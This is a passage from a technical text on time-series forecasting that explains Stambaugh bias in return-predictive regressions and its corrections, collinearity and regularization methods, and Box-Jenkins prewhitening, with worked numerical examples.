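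The bias comes from comparing the dividend yield with its average over the whole sample, which includes later values. A yield above this average tends to fall later in the sample, and a fall in the yield usually means a rise in prices. High yields therefore seem to precede high returns, although nobody could have known at the time that the yield was above its full-sample average.

To calculate the bias, split the return shock into a part that moves with the predictor's shock and a remainder:

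$$u_t = \varphi v_t + e_t, \qquad \varphi = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(u,v)}{\mathrm{var}(v)}$$

If the shocks are normal, $e_t$ is independent of the predictor at every date. Substituting into the formula for the slope gives

$$\hat\beta - \beta = \varphi(\hat\rho - \rho) + \frac{\sum_t (x_{t-1}-\bar x)\,e_t}{\sum_t (x_{t-1}-\bar x)^2}$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the least-squares estimate of $\rho$. The last term averages zero, so $E[\hat\beta-\beta] = \varphi E[\hat\rho-\rho]$ in a sample of any size. Kendall showed in 1954 that $\hat\rho$ is too low by about $(1+3\rho)/n$, which gives

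$$E[\hat\beta-\beta] \approx -\varphi\,\frac{1+3\rho}{n}$$

With 120 monthly observations, $\rho = 0.98$ and $\varphi = -0.9$, the bias is $0.9 \times 3.94/120$, or about +0.03. If the true $\beta$ is zero, the average estimate is therefore about 0.03. When $u$ and $v$ have equal variances, the standard error is typically about 0.026, so the bias is slightly more than one standard error.

Unlike chance correlations, this bias does not average out across samples. Bartlett's formula does not detect it because returns are close to white noise, and the residuals pass the usual checks. As the sample grows, the bias shrinks faster than the standard error for a fixed $\rho$ below one, but at the same rate for a random walk, so more data does not make the test reliable in that case.

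### Shared shocks and lagged feedback

Stambaugh's system has no lagged feedback. Past returns do not appear in the equation for $x$, so a test of whether they help predict the dividend yield, given its own last value, would find no effect. But the two series share a shock within each month, and that shock persists in the predictor in later months, which violates strict exogeneity.

With lagged feedback, the outcome's shock reaches the predictor a period later, even if the two series' own shocks are independent. This happens in the example where two series each depend on 0.8 times the other's last value. *Predictive Regressions* (Amihud and Hurvich, 2004) uses a 1988 result by Nicholls and Pope to give a bias formula for several predictors that follow a VAR. For this example with 100 observations, the formula gives an average estimate of about 0.78 instead of 0.8. The bias is only about a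 third of the standard error because the process is much less persistent than a dividend yield.

The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a correction for shared shocks that models the predictor as an AR(1) process is wrong when past outcomes also enter the predictor's equation.

### The augmented regression

If the forecaster could observe $v_t$, adding it to the regression would remove the bias, because the remaining error $e_t$ is independent of the whole predictor series. Amihud and Hurvich replace $v_t$ with an estimate:

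1. Regress $x_t$ on $x_{t-1}$ to obtain $\hat\rho$, and raise it to $\hat\rho^c = \hat\rho + (1+3\hat\rho)/n + 3(1+3\hat\rho)/n^2$.
2. Use $\hat\rho^c$ and a matching intercept to calculate the predictor's corrected residuals, $v^c_t$.
3. Regress $y_t$ on $x_{t-1}$ and $v^c_t$. The coefficient on $x_{t-1}$ is the corrected estimate of $\beta$, and the coefficient on $v^c_t$ estimates $\varphi$.
4. Enlarge the standard error of $\beta$, because the regression output ignores the uncertainty about $\rho$. The corrected variance is the usual one plus $\hat\varphi^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\rho^c)$.

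The first step needs the correction because ordinary residuals are uncorrelated with $x_{t-1}$ in the sample, so adding them would leave the slope unchanged. Any error that remains in $\hat\rho^c$ passes into the slope, multiplied by $\varphi$. The added residual helps only with estimation, because a forecaster does not know next month's $v$ and has to set it to zero.

Amihud and Hurvich applied the method to monthly returns on the New York Stock Exchange from May 1963 to December 1994. The correction lowered the coefficient on the dividend yield from 3.05 (t-statistic 3.02) to 2.08 (t-statistic 1.96). The book-to-market and earnings-price ratios, both highly significant under least squares, became insignificant. For 1927 to 2001, the corrected coefficient on the dividend yield was 0.37 (t-statistic 0.70).

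They also simulated the monthly model with a true coefficient of 2.08. The average estimate was 3.15 with least squares and 2.18 with the corrected method. The least squares bias was therefore 1.07, compared with the 0.97 implied by Kendall's approximation, so the approximation somewhat understates the bias for very persistent predictors.

With several predictors, the bias can be positive for some coefficients and negative for others. In one simulation, two predictors had no true effect, but their shocks were strongly correlated with each other and with the outcome. With 200 observations, least squares gave average coefficients of −1.08 and 3.86. The corrected estimates had little bias, and their standard errors were about 40 percent as large as those from least squares. The reduction in standard errors relied on knowing that neither predictor affected the other. When Amihud and Hurvich dropped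 that assumption, the method still reduced the bias but no longer lowered the variance.

### Tests that do not depend on the predictor's persistence

A test must account for both the centre and the spread of the estimate's distribution. For a very persistent predictor, both depend on how far $\rho$ is from one, which cannot be estimated precisely from a sample of ordinary length. Campbell and Yogo's 2006 test calculates a range of plausible values for $\rho$ and then allows for all of them. Taylor explains that the test handles only one predictor, which must be strongly persistent.

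Kostakis, Magdalinos and Stamatogiannis (2015), in *Robust Econometric Inference for Stock Return Predictability*, use a method called IVX, which Phillips and Magdalinos introduced in 2009. It builds an *instrument*, a substitute variable that tracks the predictor but whose persistence the researcher chooses:

$$z_t = r z_{t-1} + (x_t - x_{t-1}), \qquad z_0 = 0, \qquad r = 1 - \frac{1}{n^{0.95}}$$

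If $r$ were one, $z_t$ would equal the predictor minus its starting value. If $r$ were zero, it would be the latest change. With 250 observations $r$ is 0.995, so the instrument follows the predictor closely over short periods but gradually forgets older movements. The slope estimate is then

$$\hat\beta_{IVX} = \frac{\sum_t z_{t-1}(y_t-\bar y)}{\sum_t z_{t-1}(x_{t-1}-\bar x)}$$

Because the researcher sets the instrument's persistence, the test statistic has a standard chi-squared distribution in large samples, whether the predictor is stationary or a random walk. The test includes a small-sample adjustment for estimating the intercept and can assess several predictors jointly.

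In simulations by Kostakis and colleagues, the two-sided test had a false positive rate close to the intended 5 percent with 250 or more observations. In a regression with three predictors, the false positive rate for the separate test of the random-walk predictor reached about 8 percent.

One-sided tests are less reliable. In simulations reported by Taylor, with 250 observations, a random-walk predictor and a shock correlation of −0.95, a 5 percent test for a negative effect rejected only 0.1 percent of the time, which suggests that the estimates still tend to be too high. A bootstrap raised the rate to 4.1 percent. The bootstrap multiplies each date's two residuals by the same random number, which preserves their correlation, and rebuilds the predictor from the results. *Extensions to IVX Methods of Inference for Return Predictability* also finds that bootstrap versions are considerably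 more accurate in small samples.

In IVX tests on American data for 1927 to 2012, the earnings-price ratio, the book-to-market ratio and net share issuance predicted returns one period ahead. This evidence almost entirely disappeared in the data after 1952, when a measure of consumption relative to wealth was the only single predictor that remained strongly significant. The earnings-price ratio and the Treasury bill rate were also significant as a pair in both periods.

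### Longer horizons and more countries

Researchers often turn to returns over several years, where the coefficients are larger. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, show that the bias grows too. Regressing $J$-period returns on $x$ at every date, so that successive returns overlap, gives a bias of

$$E[\hat\beta_J-\beta_J] \approx -\frac{\varphi}{n}\left[J(1+\rho) + 2\rho\,\frac{1-\rho^J}{1-\rho}\right]$$

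if the true coefficient is zero. With $J=1$ this is Stambaugh's formula. In the example with 120 months, the bias rises from 0.03 for one-month returns to 0.34 for twelve-month returns. A coefficient that increases with the horizon is therefore what one would expect from a useless predictor, although real predictability by a persistent variable produces the same pattern.

Overlapping returns provide many more observations than non-overlapping ones, but the bias is up to 20 percent larger in the cases Boudoukh and colleagues calculated. For the dividend-price ratio from 1947 to 2009, coefficients that had looked economically large became small after their correction. Most of the evidence for other valuation ratios also disappeared, with a couple of exceptions. *Taking Stock of Long-Horizon Predictability Tests* (Kostakis, Magdalinos and Stamatogiannis, 2022) reports that commonly used long-horizon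 tests also produced too many false positives.

Pooling data from many countries makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Researchers usually subtract each country's own average, which again brings future values into every observation. Economists call the resulting bias the Nickell bias when the pooled regression is of a series on its own past. *Nickell Meets Stambaugh* (Liao, Mei and Shi, 2024) analyses how it combines with the Stambaugh bias.

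Suppose the data cover 25 countries with independent shocks, each with the same 120 months and parameters as before. Pooling averages out the part of the bias that comes from the denominators of separate regressions, leaving a bias of about 0.02. But the standard error falls to about 0.005, so even when the predictor is useless, the t-statistic averages about 3.6 and a test would nearly always find an effect.

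Subtracting an estimate of the bias from the ordinary pooled coefficient does not work when $\rho$ is close to one, because it would require an impossibly accurate estimate of $\rho$. Liao and colleagues instead apply IVX twice, once to estimate $\beta$ with less bias and again to estimate the $\rho$ needed to correct the remaining bias. The resulting test is valid for both stationary and highly persistent predictors, even when there are about as many countries as time periods.

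### From tests to forecasts

The bias matters to a forecaster to the extent that it raises forecast errors. In the 120-month example, the predictor's standard deviation is about five times that of its shocks. When the predictor is one standard deviation from its mean, a bias of 0.03 shifts the forecast by 0.15 standard deviations of the return shock and raises the expected squared error by about 2 percent. Sampling error in the coefficient adds nearly as much error, and correcting the bias does not remove it.

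These losses are large compared with what return forecasters can hope to gain. With 120 observations, even a stationary predictor whose coefficient is estimated without bias would make forecasts worse if its true $R^2$ were 0.5 percent, because estimating the coefficient adds about 0.8 percent to the mean squared error.

Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested this with forecasts of the US equity premium, the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. At each date they estimated every model on earlier data only and compared its forecast with the average premium up to then. The out-of-sample $R^2$ is one minus the model's mean squared error divided by that of the historical average, so before adjustment a negative value means that the historical average did better. The table gives the adjusted $R^2$ for annual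 forecasts, in percent, for data up to 2005. Adjusting for the number of coefficients lowers the values, which is why the investment-capital ratio has a negative value even though its forecasts had a slightly smaller error than the historical average over the whole out-of-sample period.

| Predictor | Fitted data | Out of sample | Out of sample, last 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.5 | −2.1 | −15.1 |
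| Earnings-price ratio | 1.1 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.2 | −1.7 | −29.3 |
| Investment-capital ratio | 6.6 | −1.8 | −18.0 |
| Share of equity in new issues | 9.2 | 2.0 | −15.3 |

A regression on nearly all the predictors had the highest fitted value of the models they tested on this basis, 13.8 percent, but its out-of-sample value was −139 percent.

Welch and Goyal then tried two bias corrections on monthly data, Stambaugh's and Lewellen's. Lewellen's assumes that $\rho$ is almost one, which gives the largest plausible correction. The table shows the adjusted out-of-sample $R^2$ in percent.

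| Predictor | Least squares | Stambaugh correction | Lewellen correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings-price ratio | −1.21 | −0.54 | −0.01 |
| Book-to-market ratio | −2.45 | −1.61 | −0.31 |
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.15 | −0.31 | −1.03 |

They conclude that neither correction improves the forecasts. That is a little too strong, since both raised the out-of-sample $R^2$ of the first two ratios. But only one corrected forecast in the table, Lewellen's for the earnings-price ratio, had a smaller error than the historical average, and the gain was too small to make the adjusted $R^2$ positive. That correction also cut the fitted $R^2$ from 0.54 to 0.02 percent, so much of the improvement came from almost ignoring the predictor.

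Bias is probably not the main reason for the failures. It shrinks as the sample grows, so if it were the main reason, forecasts should have improved over time. Welch and Goyal found that forecasts were good early and poor later, and that much of the early success came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. They attribute this to unstable relationships, which correcting for $\rho$ cannot fix.

Critics of Welch and Goyal objected that out-of-sample tests detect real relationships less often than full-sample tests. Welch and Goyal accept this for a stable, correctly specified model, but argue that the comparison is meant to test whether the model is stable, which is the relevant question for a forecaster.

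Some later methods did better. Ferreira and Santa-Clara (2008), in *Forecasting Stock Market Returns*, forecast the dividend yield, earnings growth and growth in the price-earnings ratio separately and added the results. Their out-of-sample $R^2$ was nearly 1.6 percent for monthly returns and 16.7 percent for yearly returns.

Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, retested 29 predictors from 26 later papers with data up to 2021. More than a third were no longer significant even in sample, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample. A few still performed reasonably well.

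The best predictor also changes from study to study. In the out-of-sample return forecasts of *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), only the dividend-price ratio beat the historical mean, although the ratio had failed in Welch and Goyal's tests. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) notes that none of the many proposed predictors consistently dominates, and averages forecasts across 20 of them.

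## What collinear predictors do to coefficients and forecasts

Least-squares coefficients vary from sample to sample even when they are unbiased, and they vary more when the predictors are strongly correlated. This is a serious problem for interpreting the coefficients, but it affects forecasts mainly when the predictors stop moving together.

### Variance inflation

Suppose a regression has $T$ observations and white-noise errors with variance $\sigma^2$. In a large sample, the variance of the coefficient on predictor $j$ is

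$$\mathrm{Var}(b_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{T s_j^2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-R_j^2}$$

where $s_j^2$ is the variance of the predictor and $R_j^2$ is the share of it that the other predictors explain. The second fraction is the *variance inflation factor*. It is 1 for a predictor that is uncorrelated with the others and 10 for one whose variance they explain to 90 percent. The regression can learn about a coefficient only from the part of the predictor that the others do not reproduce.

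Lags of a persistent series have high factors. In an AR(1) series with $\phi = 0.95$, two adjacent lags each explain $0.95^2$, or 90 percent, of the other's variance, so both have a factor of 10.3. A lag with another on either side has the factor

$$\frac{1+\phi^2}{1-\phi^2} = \frac{1.9025}{0.0975} \approx 19.5$$

The standard error of the middle lag's coefficient is 4.4 times what it would be if the lags were uncorrelated. Adding more distant lags does not raise this factor, because they contain no information about the middle value beyond what its two neighbours provide.

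A coefficient can be precise even when its variance inflation factor is high. In a regression of the AR(1) series on its own lags, the variance of the predictors is 10.3 times that of the innovations, which offsets most of the inflation. The variance of the middle coefficient is then $(1+\phi^2)/T$, so its standard error with 100 observations is 0.14, compared with 0.10 for white noise. The coefficients on the same lags could be very imprecise in an equation for a noisier series.

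### Strong and weak combinations

The variance inflation factor gives one number for each predictor but does not show which predictors are involved. Belsley and Klema (1974), in *Detecting and Assessing the Problems Caused by Multicollinearity*, used the singular value decomposition for this. It replaces the predictors with the same number of weighted combinations that are uncorrelated with each other. Each combination has a singular value. If the predictors have mean zero, the squared singular value divided by $T$ is the variance of the combination, $d_i$. The variance of a coefficient is then a sum over the combinations:

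$$\mathrm{Var}(b_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}\sum_i \frac{v_{ji}^2}{d_i}$$

Here $v_{ji}$ is the weight of predictor $j$ in combination $i$. A combination that hardly varies in the data has a small $d_i$, which adds a large term to the variance of the coefficient on every predictor in it.

For the two identical AR(1) series from the first section, scaled to variance 1, the combinations are the sum and the difference of the series, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Their variances are 2 and 0. The data therefore determine only the total of the two weights. For example, the weights $\phi/2$ and $\phi/2$ fit the data exactly as well as $100\phi$ and $-99\phi$, because both pairs add up to $\phi$.

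The choice between the pairs affects the forecast once the copy is no longer exact. If a recording error makes the second series 0.1 higher than the first, the forecast changes by $0.05\phi$ with equal weights and by $-9.9\phi$ with the extreme pair.

Predictors are rarely exact copies of each other. If two predictors each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, their principal components have variances of 1.99 and 0.01, and each predictor has a variance inflation factor of about 50. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, the standard error is 0.71 for each coefficient, 0.10 for their sum and 1.41 for their difference.

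Belsley and Klema proposed two diagnostics. The first is the *condition number*, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, which is about 14 in this example. The second is a table of the share of each coefficient's variance that comes from each singular value. Here the smaller singular value accounts for 99.5 percent of the variance of each coefficient. Collinearity involves at least two predictors, so its sign is a single small singular value that accounts for most of the variance of two or more coefficients. If a coefficient is imprecise without this pattern, the cause is probably noise or a lack of data.

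Collinearity among some predictors does not affect the coefficients of predictors orthogonal to them. Belsley and Klema illustrate this with a five-column matrix in which the fifth column is exactly twice the fourth, and both are orthogonal to the first three. The smallest singular value is zero apart from rounding error, yet it does not affect the first three coefficients.

Checking pairwise correlations can miss collinearity. If three uncorrelated predictors have equal variance and a fourth is their average, the four are perfectly collinear, but the highest correlation between any two is 0.58.

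### When forecasts suffer

A forecast depends on the coefficients only through the values the predictors take. Hendry gives the variance of the forecast error for a regression with known future predictors. In terms of the combinations it is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{d_i}\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the new value of combination $i$. The 1 stands for the noise, and the rest comes from estimating the coefficients.

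For the two predictors with a correlation of 0.99, the sum in the formula is $2/1.99$, or about 1, when the new values are (1, 1), and $2/0.01$, or 200, when they are (1, −1). The estimation part of the variance is therefore about 200 times larger at the second point. With 100 observations, the total error variance is $1.01\sigma^2$ at (1, 1) and $3\sigma^2$ at (1, −1).

The second point would be extremely unusual while the pattern holds, because the predictors would have to differ by 2 when their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. On average, $z_i^2$ equals $d_i$, so each combination, strong or weak, adds $1/T$ to the relative error variance. With 100 observations, two predictors add 2 percent, whether their correlation is 0.99 or zero. This is why Hendry calls collinearity irrelevant to forecasting as long as the predictors' behaviour stays constant.

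The textbook section *Correlation, causation and forecasting* similarly advises that collinearity is not a problem if the future values of the predictors are within their historical ranges. This condition is too weak, because the forecast is worst at values of 1 and −1, which are each only one standard deviation from the mean and so well within range. The forecaster has to check whether the combination of values has occurred before.

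Scenario forecasts often assume that predictors that moved together in the past will move separately. The textbook describes a company that gains a competitor in January 2008, just as the economy begins to decline. The model cannot separate the two effects, which does little harm to forecasts as long as both continue. But forecasting sales if the economy recovers and the competitor stays requires separating them.

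Lags of a single series can also depart from their usual pattern. In a regression of an AR(1) series on its last two values, the part of the forecast error variance that comes from estimating the coefficients depends on the latest innovation. With 100 observations, an innovation of four standard deviations alone adds 16 percent to the error variance, compared with 1 percent on average.

### When the pattern changes

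Hendry also considers a lasting change in how the predictors move together while their true coefficients stay the same. If the variance of combination $i$ changes from $d_i$ to $d_i^*$, its contribution to the relative error variance changes from $1/T$ to $d_i^*/(T d_i)$. In Hendry's example, the smallest variance rises from 0.001 to 0.1, which doubles the error variance with 100 observations. The next table shows the effect for two predictors whose correlation was 0.99 in the 100 observations used to fit the model.

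| Correlation in the forecast period | Increase in error variance from estimation |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.8% |
| 0 | 100.5% |

The correlation between predictors can change without a break in the economy, because unrelated persistent predictors can be collinear by chance. For two random walks with a sample correlation of 0.83, the increase rises from 2 to 6.4 percent if the correlation disappears.

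Hendry, drawing on joint work with Michael Clements, concludes that a simpler model could forecast better when collinearity changes. Suppose the forecaster drops the second predictor, $x_2$, and keeps the first, $x_1$. Let $r$ be their old correlation and $g = x_2 - r x_1$ the part of $x_2$ that departs from the old pattern. Dropping $x_2$ adds about $\beta_2^2 g^2$ to the squared error, where $\beta_2$ is its true coefficient, while keeping it adds about $g^2$ times the variance of the estimated coefficient. The simpler model therefore forecasts better only if $\beta_2^2$ is roughly smaller than that variance.

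Keeping $x_2$ and dropping it each add expected squared forecast error proportional to $g^2$, so a change in the pattern makes the choice matter more but does not change which option is better. Dropping $x_2$ is better only if its true coefficient is smaller in magnitude than the standard error of the estimate, which is 0.71 in the example. The forecaster does not know the true coefficient, and the estimate is unreliable when the predictors are collinear.

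The case for a simpler model is stronger when the dropped variable is only a stand-in for an omitted one. Hendry notes that if the stand-in's behaviour changes, a model without it would forecast better, and only later re-estimation reveals that the stand-in was irrelevant.

When the process generating the data does not change, Hendry finds little benefit from simpler models. For an AR(1) process with mean zero, estimating $\phi$ gives better $h$-step forecasts than setting it to zero roughly when the t-statistic of $\phi$ exceeds $h$. With $\phi = 0.5$ and 100 observations, the theoretical t-statistic is 5.8, so setting $\phi$ to zero is better from six steps on. At six steps, the gain is about 0.002 percent of the variance of the series.

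### A shared component

Predictors are often collinear because they share an underlying movement. Vlachos and Kugiumtzis simulated this by adding one AR(1) series, multiplied by a constant $c$, to several others. The shared series had an AR coefficient of −0.76, so it tended to change sign between steps. One of the others had an AR coefficient of 0.59 and was moderately persistent.

If both have innovations of variance 1, the variances are $1/(1-0.76^2) = 2.37$ and $1/(1-0.59^2) = 1.53$. The autocovariance of a sum of independent series is the sum of their autocovariances. With $c = 1$, the lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore

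$$\frac{-0.76 \times 2.37 + 0.59 \times 1.53}{2.37 + 1.53} \approx -0.23$$

The shared component changes the sign of the autocorrelation, and its influence grows with $c$.

| Size of the shared component, $c$ | Lag-1 autocorrelation of the combined series |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 1 | −0.23 |
| 2 | −0.57 |

With $c = 1$, the lag-2 autocorrelation is 0.49, whereas an AR(1) series with $\phi = -0.23$ would have 0.05. Forecasting the combined series from its own past alone requires a longer model than either component does, and the best such forecast has an error variance of 2.92.

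If the forecaster can also observe the shared series $s_t$, the best forecast of the combined series $y$ is

$$\hat y_{t+1} = 0.59\,y_t - 1.35\,s_t$$

and the error variance falls to 2. The coefficient of −1.35 is not the effect of the shared series, which is −0.76. It also subtracts the 0.59 that the first term wrongly applies to the shared part of $y_t$.

Two series that both contain the component are correlated. If the second has a coefficient of 0.62, their correlation in the same period is 0.60. Each has a correlation of −0.46 with the other's previous value, although neither affects the other.

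Vlachos and Kugiumtzis claim that multicollinearity creates spurious autocorrelation. The most sensible reading is that the shared component causes both, rather than the collinearity causing the autocorrelation. The autocorrelation is a true property of the combined series.

### Trading days

Vlachos and Kugiumtzis cite a 1987 study by Salinas and Hillmer on collinearity in monthly data with trading-day effects. For example, a shop that sells most on Saturdays will have higher sales in a month with five Saturdays than in one with four. The obvious model regresses monthly sales on seven predictors: the number of Mondays in the month, the number of Tuesdays, and so on.

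The numbers of Mondays, Tuesdays and so on in a month add up to the length of the month, which varies from year to year only in February. Forecasters often model the year-on-year change in a monthly series to remove its seasonal pattern. The year-on-year changes in the seven counts add up to zero except in a February with 29 days and in the February after it. Adding the same amount to all seven coefficients therefore alters the fitted changes in only two months out of every 48.

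Ten years of data contain about five such months. If the errors in the year-on-year changes are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the average daily effect has a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{5}$, or $0.45\sigma$. Each count has a variance inflation factor of about 9, and the estimated effects of any two days have a correlation between 0.85 and 0.89. The difference between the effects of neighbouring days, such as Friday and Saturday, has a smaller standard error of $0.26\sigma$.

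The forecasts are mostly unaffected. Estimating the seven coefficients adds about 5 percent to the error variance in an ordinary month and 22 percent in a February with 29 days, when the forecast depends on the average daily effect. The usual solution is to replace the seven counts with six differences between counts and the length of the month. This leaves the forecasts unchanged but puts the imprecisely estimated average daily effect in a separate coefficient.

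### What regularization does to the weak combinations

Least squares can be calculated by regressing the outcome on each combination separately and adding the results. Most forms of regularization use the same regressions but multiply each result by a weight $w_i$ before adding. De Mol, Giannone and Reichlin (2008), in *Forecasting using a large number of predictors*, compare three methods this way. Least squares gives every combination a weight of one. Ridge regression with a penalty $\nu$ on the sum of squared coefficients gives

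$$w_i = \frac{d_i}{d_i + \nu/T}$$

so it reduces the weak combinations most. *Principal component regression* keeps the combinations with the largest variances at full weight and drops the rest.

Ridge and principal component regression set the relative weights without using the outcome, whereas *partial least squares* uses it. Its first component weights each predictor by its covariance with the outcome, and later components repeat this with what remains after the earlier ones are removed. With one component, $w_i = d_i/\theta$, where $\theta$ is the variance of that component. With as many components as predictors, the method is the same as least squares. Carrasco and Rossi also consider the Landweber-Fridman method, which approaches the least-squares solution in small steps and stops early. After $m$ steps of size $a$, the weight is $1-(1-a d_i)^m$, so combinations with large $d_i$ reach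 nearly full weight while the weights on those with small $d_i$ are still close to zero.

The next table shows the results of these methods for the two predictors with a correlation of 0.99. The combinations are their sum and difference. The true coefficients are 1 and 0, the noise variance is 1, there are 100 observations, and the ridge penalty is 10. The last two columns give the expected squared forecast error beyond the noise.

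| Method | Weight on sum | Weight on difference | Extra error, correlation stays 0.99 | Extra error, correlation falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 0.020 | 1.01 |
| Ridge regression | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.016 | 0.43 |
| First principal component | 1 | 0 | 0.015 | 0.51 |
| Partial least squares, one component | 1.00 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.50 |

While the predictors stay correlated, regularization lowers the total error variance by only about half a percent. It helps much more when the correlation disappears, even though ridge regression estimates the coefficients at 0.52 and 0.43 on average, when the true values are 1 and 0.

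The result depends on the size of the true coefficients. If they are 2 and 0, the extra error for ridge regression is 0.035 when the correlation holds and 1.67 when it disappears, so least squares is better in both cases. All three methods in effect assume that predictors that move together have similar effects. They help when the difference between those effects is small compared with the error in estimating it.

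Regularization does the most harm when the outcome depends on a combination of predictors that varies little. De Mol and colleagues warn that ridge and principal component forecasts will then be poor. For example, long-term and short-term interest rates move closely together, so the gap between them varies much less than their average. If output depends on the gap, both methods would discard or shrink its contribution. A forecaster who suspects this can add the gap as a separate predictor, scaled to the same variance as the others.

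### Factor models and Bayesian priors

The strong combinations should matter most under a *factor model*, in which a few unobserved factors drive both the outcome and the shared movements of the predictors, and the remaining variation in each predictor is irrelevant to the outcome. Forecasters usually estimate the factors by the first few principal components and regress the outcome on them.

In the simplest case, each of $n$ predictors is the sum of one factor with variance 1 and its own independent noise with variance 1. The best estimate of the factor gives each predictor a weight of $1/(n+1)$, and its error variance is also $1/(n+1)$. Adding collinear predictors improves the estimate because their noise averages out, but it also shrinks each coefficient, from 0.5 with one predictor to about 0.05 with twenty.

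De Mol and colleagues prove a general version of this result for ridge regression. If the predictors have a factor structure and the penalty grows at a suitable rate with the number of predictors, the forecasts approach those one could make by observing the factors. The factors must dominate the other movements in the predictors, but the predictors may outnumber the observations.

The ridge penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. If the forecaster's prior for each coefficient is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the most probable coefficients after seeing the data are the ridge estimates with $\nu = \sigma^2/\tau^2$. Belsley and Klema objected to ridge regression without such a prior. In their view, overcoming collinearity requires additional information, such as new data in which the predictors move separately, outside estimates of some coefficients, or a prior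 distribution.

The Minnesota prior, which Litterman and colleagues developed in the 1980s for Bayesian VARs, shrinks coefficients on distant lags more than those on recent ones, and coefficients on other series more than those on a series' own past. A common version penalizes lag 2 four times as heavily as lag 1. If the two lags were perfectly collinear, the data would determine only the sum of their coefficients, and the prior would assign 80 percent of it to lag 1 and 20 percent to lag 2. Ordinary ridge regression would split it equally.

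### Forecast comparisons

De Mol and colleagues compared the methods on 131 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2003. They forecast industrial production and consumer price inflation 12 months ahead for 1970 to 2002, re-estimating the models every month on the latest ten years of data. Least squares was impossible because there were more predictors than months in each ten-year window. The benchmark was a random walk with drift.

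Over the whole period, principal components gave much better forecasts than the random walk. The advantage disappeared when the regression used too many components, and the forecasts could then vary more than the series itself. Ridge regression had similar errors for penalties between half and ten times the number of predictors, or about 65 to 1,300. Within that range, a combination of predictors that accounts for a fifth of their total variance has a weight of roughly 0.7 to 0.98, and one of average variance has a weight of 0.08 to 0.6.

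The ridge and principal component forecasts were also highly correlated with each other, especially at the ridge penalties that gave the best forecasts. De Mol and colleagues attribute this to collinearity, since a few combinations of the predictors account for most of the variation in the data and both methods rely on them. The LASSO, which selects individual predictors, gave similar errors when it selected between 5 and 25 predictors, but its selection changed over time.

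The gains came from the first half of the period. From 1985 to 2002, principal components did worse than the random walk, and ridge regression did slightly better only for inflation and only with intermediate penalties. Regularization reduces the error from estimating many coefficients, but it cannot help if the predictors are no longer informative.

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, asked whether economic predictions depend on a few variables or on many. In their model, each coefficient is nonzero with probability $q$, and the nonzero ones come from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2\gamma^2$. Ridge regression is the case $q = 1$, and a small $q$ means only a few predictors matter. They estimated both $q$ and $\gamma$, so the data determined the balance between selecting predictors and shrinking their coefficients.

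They applied it to six well-known datasets, and only one, on crime rates in US states, clearly favoured a small set of predictors. In the other five, larger models were more likely, and those with more predictors had stronger shrinkage. The data gave much weaker evidence about which predictors belonged in the model. Their forecasts on new data beat those of models with few predictors in all six cases. Only two of the six cases involve forecasting a single series over time (US economic activity and the equity premium), so the evidence for time-series forecasting is narrower than the total suggests.

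Giannone and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data with 100 predictors and 200 observations. The predictors were correlated like successive values of an AR(1) series with $\phi = 0.75$, and 5, 10 or all 100 of them affected the outcome. The estimates of $q$ were accurate when the predictors explained 25 or 50 percent of the outcome's variance. When the predictors explained only 5 percent, the estimates tended towards zero, so the method would, if anything, understate the number of relevant predictors in data that are hard to predict.

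A prediction can depend on many variables through a single combination of them. If the outcome depends only on the first principal component, the model has one term when written in components, but nearly every predictor has a nonzero coefficient when the same model is written in the original variables. The results of De Mol and colleagues and of Giannone and colleagues are therefore compatible.

*Ridge regularized estimation of VAR models for inference* (Ballarin, 2024) compares ridge and Bayesian methods in VARs. The simulations used a system of three series and a five-lag VAR of seven macroeconomic series to evaluate confidence intervals for impulse responses, the effects of a shock to one series on the others over time. Ridge regression could give shorter intervals than methods without regularization, but Bayesian estimators performed best overall because their priors are more flexible.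 Shorter intervals do not guarantee smaller forecast errors, since impulse responses depend on individual coefficients and forecasts may not.

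## Filtering each series before comparing it with others

Prewhitening changes the data, unlike regularization, which only restricts the coefficients. Box and Jenkins made prewhitening the standard way to find the lags at which one series affects another. It is reliable when there is a single predictor that the outcome does not influence, but not when there is feedback or several correlated predictors.

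### One predictor and one direction of influence

Suppose the outcome responds to current and past values of one predictor:

$$y_t = v_0 x_t + v_1 x_{t-1} + v_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + n_t$$

The noise $n_t$ may be autocorrelated but is independent of $x$ at every date. The analyst wants the weights $v_k$. Gu (2024), in *Transfer Function Models*, sets out the Box-Jenkins procedure:

1. Fit a model to $x$ alone and keep its residuals, $\alpha_t$, which should be white noise.
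2. Apply the same filter to $y$ and call the result $\beta_t$. If $x$ is an AR(1) process with $\phi = 0.6$, then $\alpha_t = x_t - 0.6x_{t-1}$ and $\beta_t = y_t - 0.6y_{t-1}$.
3. Calculate the correlation $r_k$ between $\alpha_{t-k}$ and $\beta_t$ at each lag $k$.
4. Estimate each weight as $\hat v_k = r_k\,s_\beta/s_\alpha$, where $s_\alpha$ and $s_\beta$ are the standard deviations of the filtered series.

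Filtering both sides of the equation in the same way leaves the weights unchanged:

$$\beta_t = v_0\alpha_t + v_1\alpha_{t-1} + v_2\alpha_{t-2} + \dots + e_t$$

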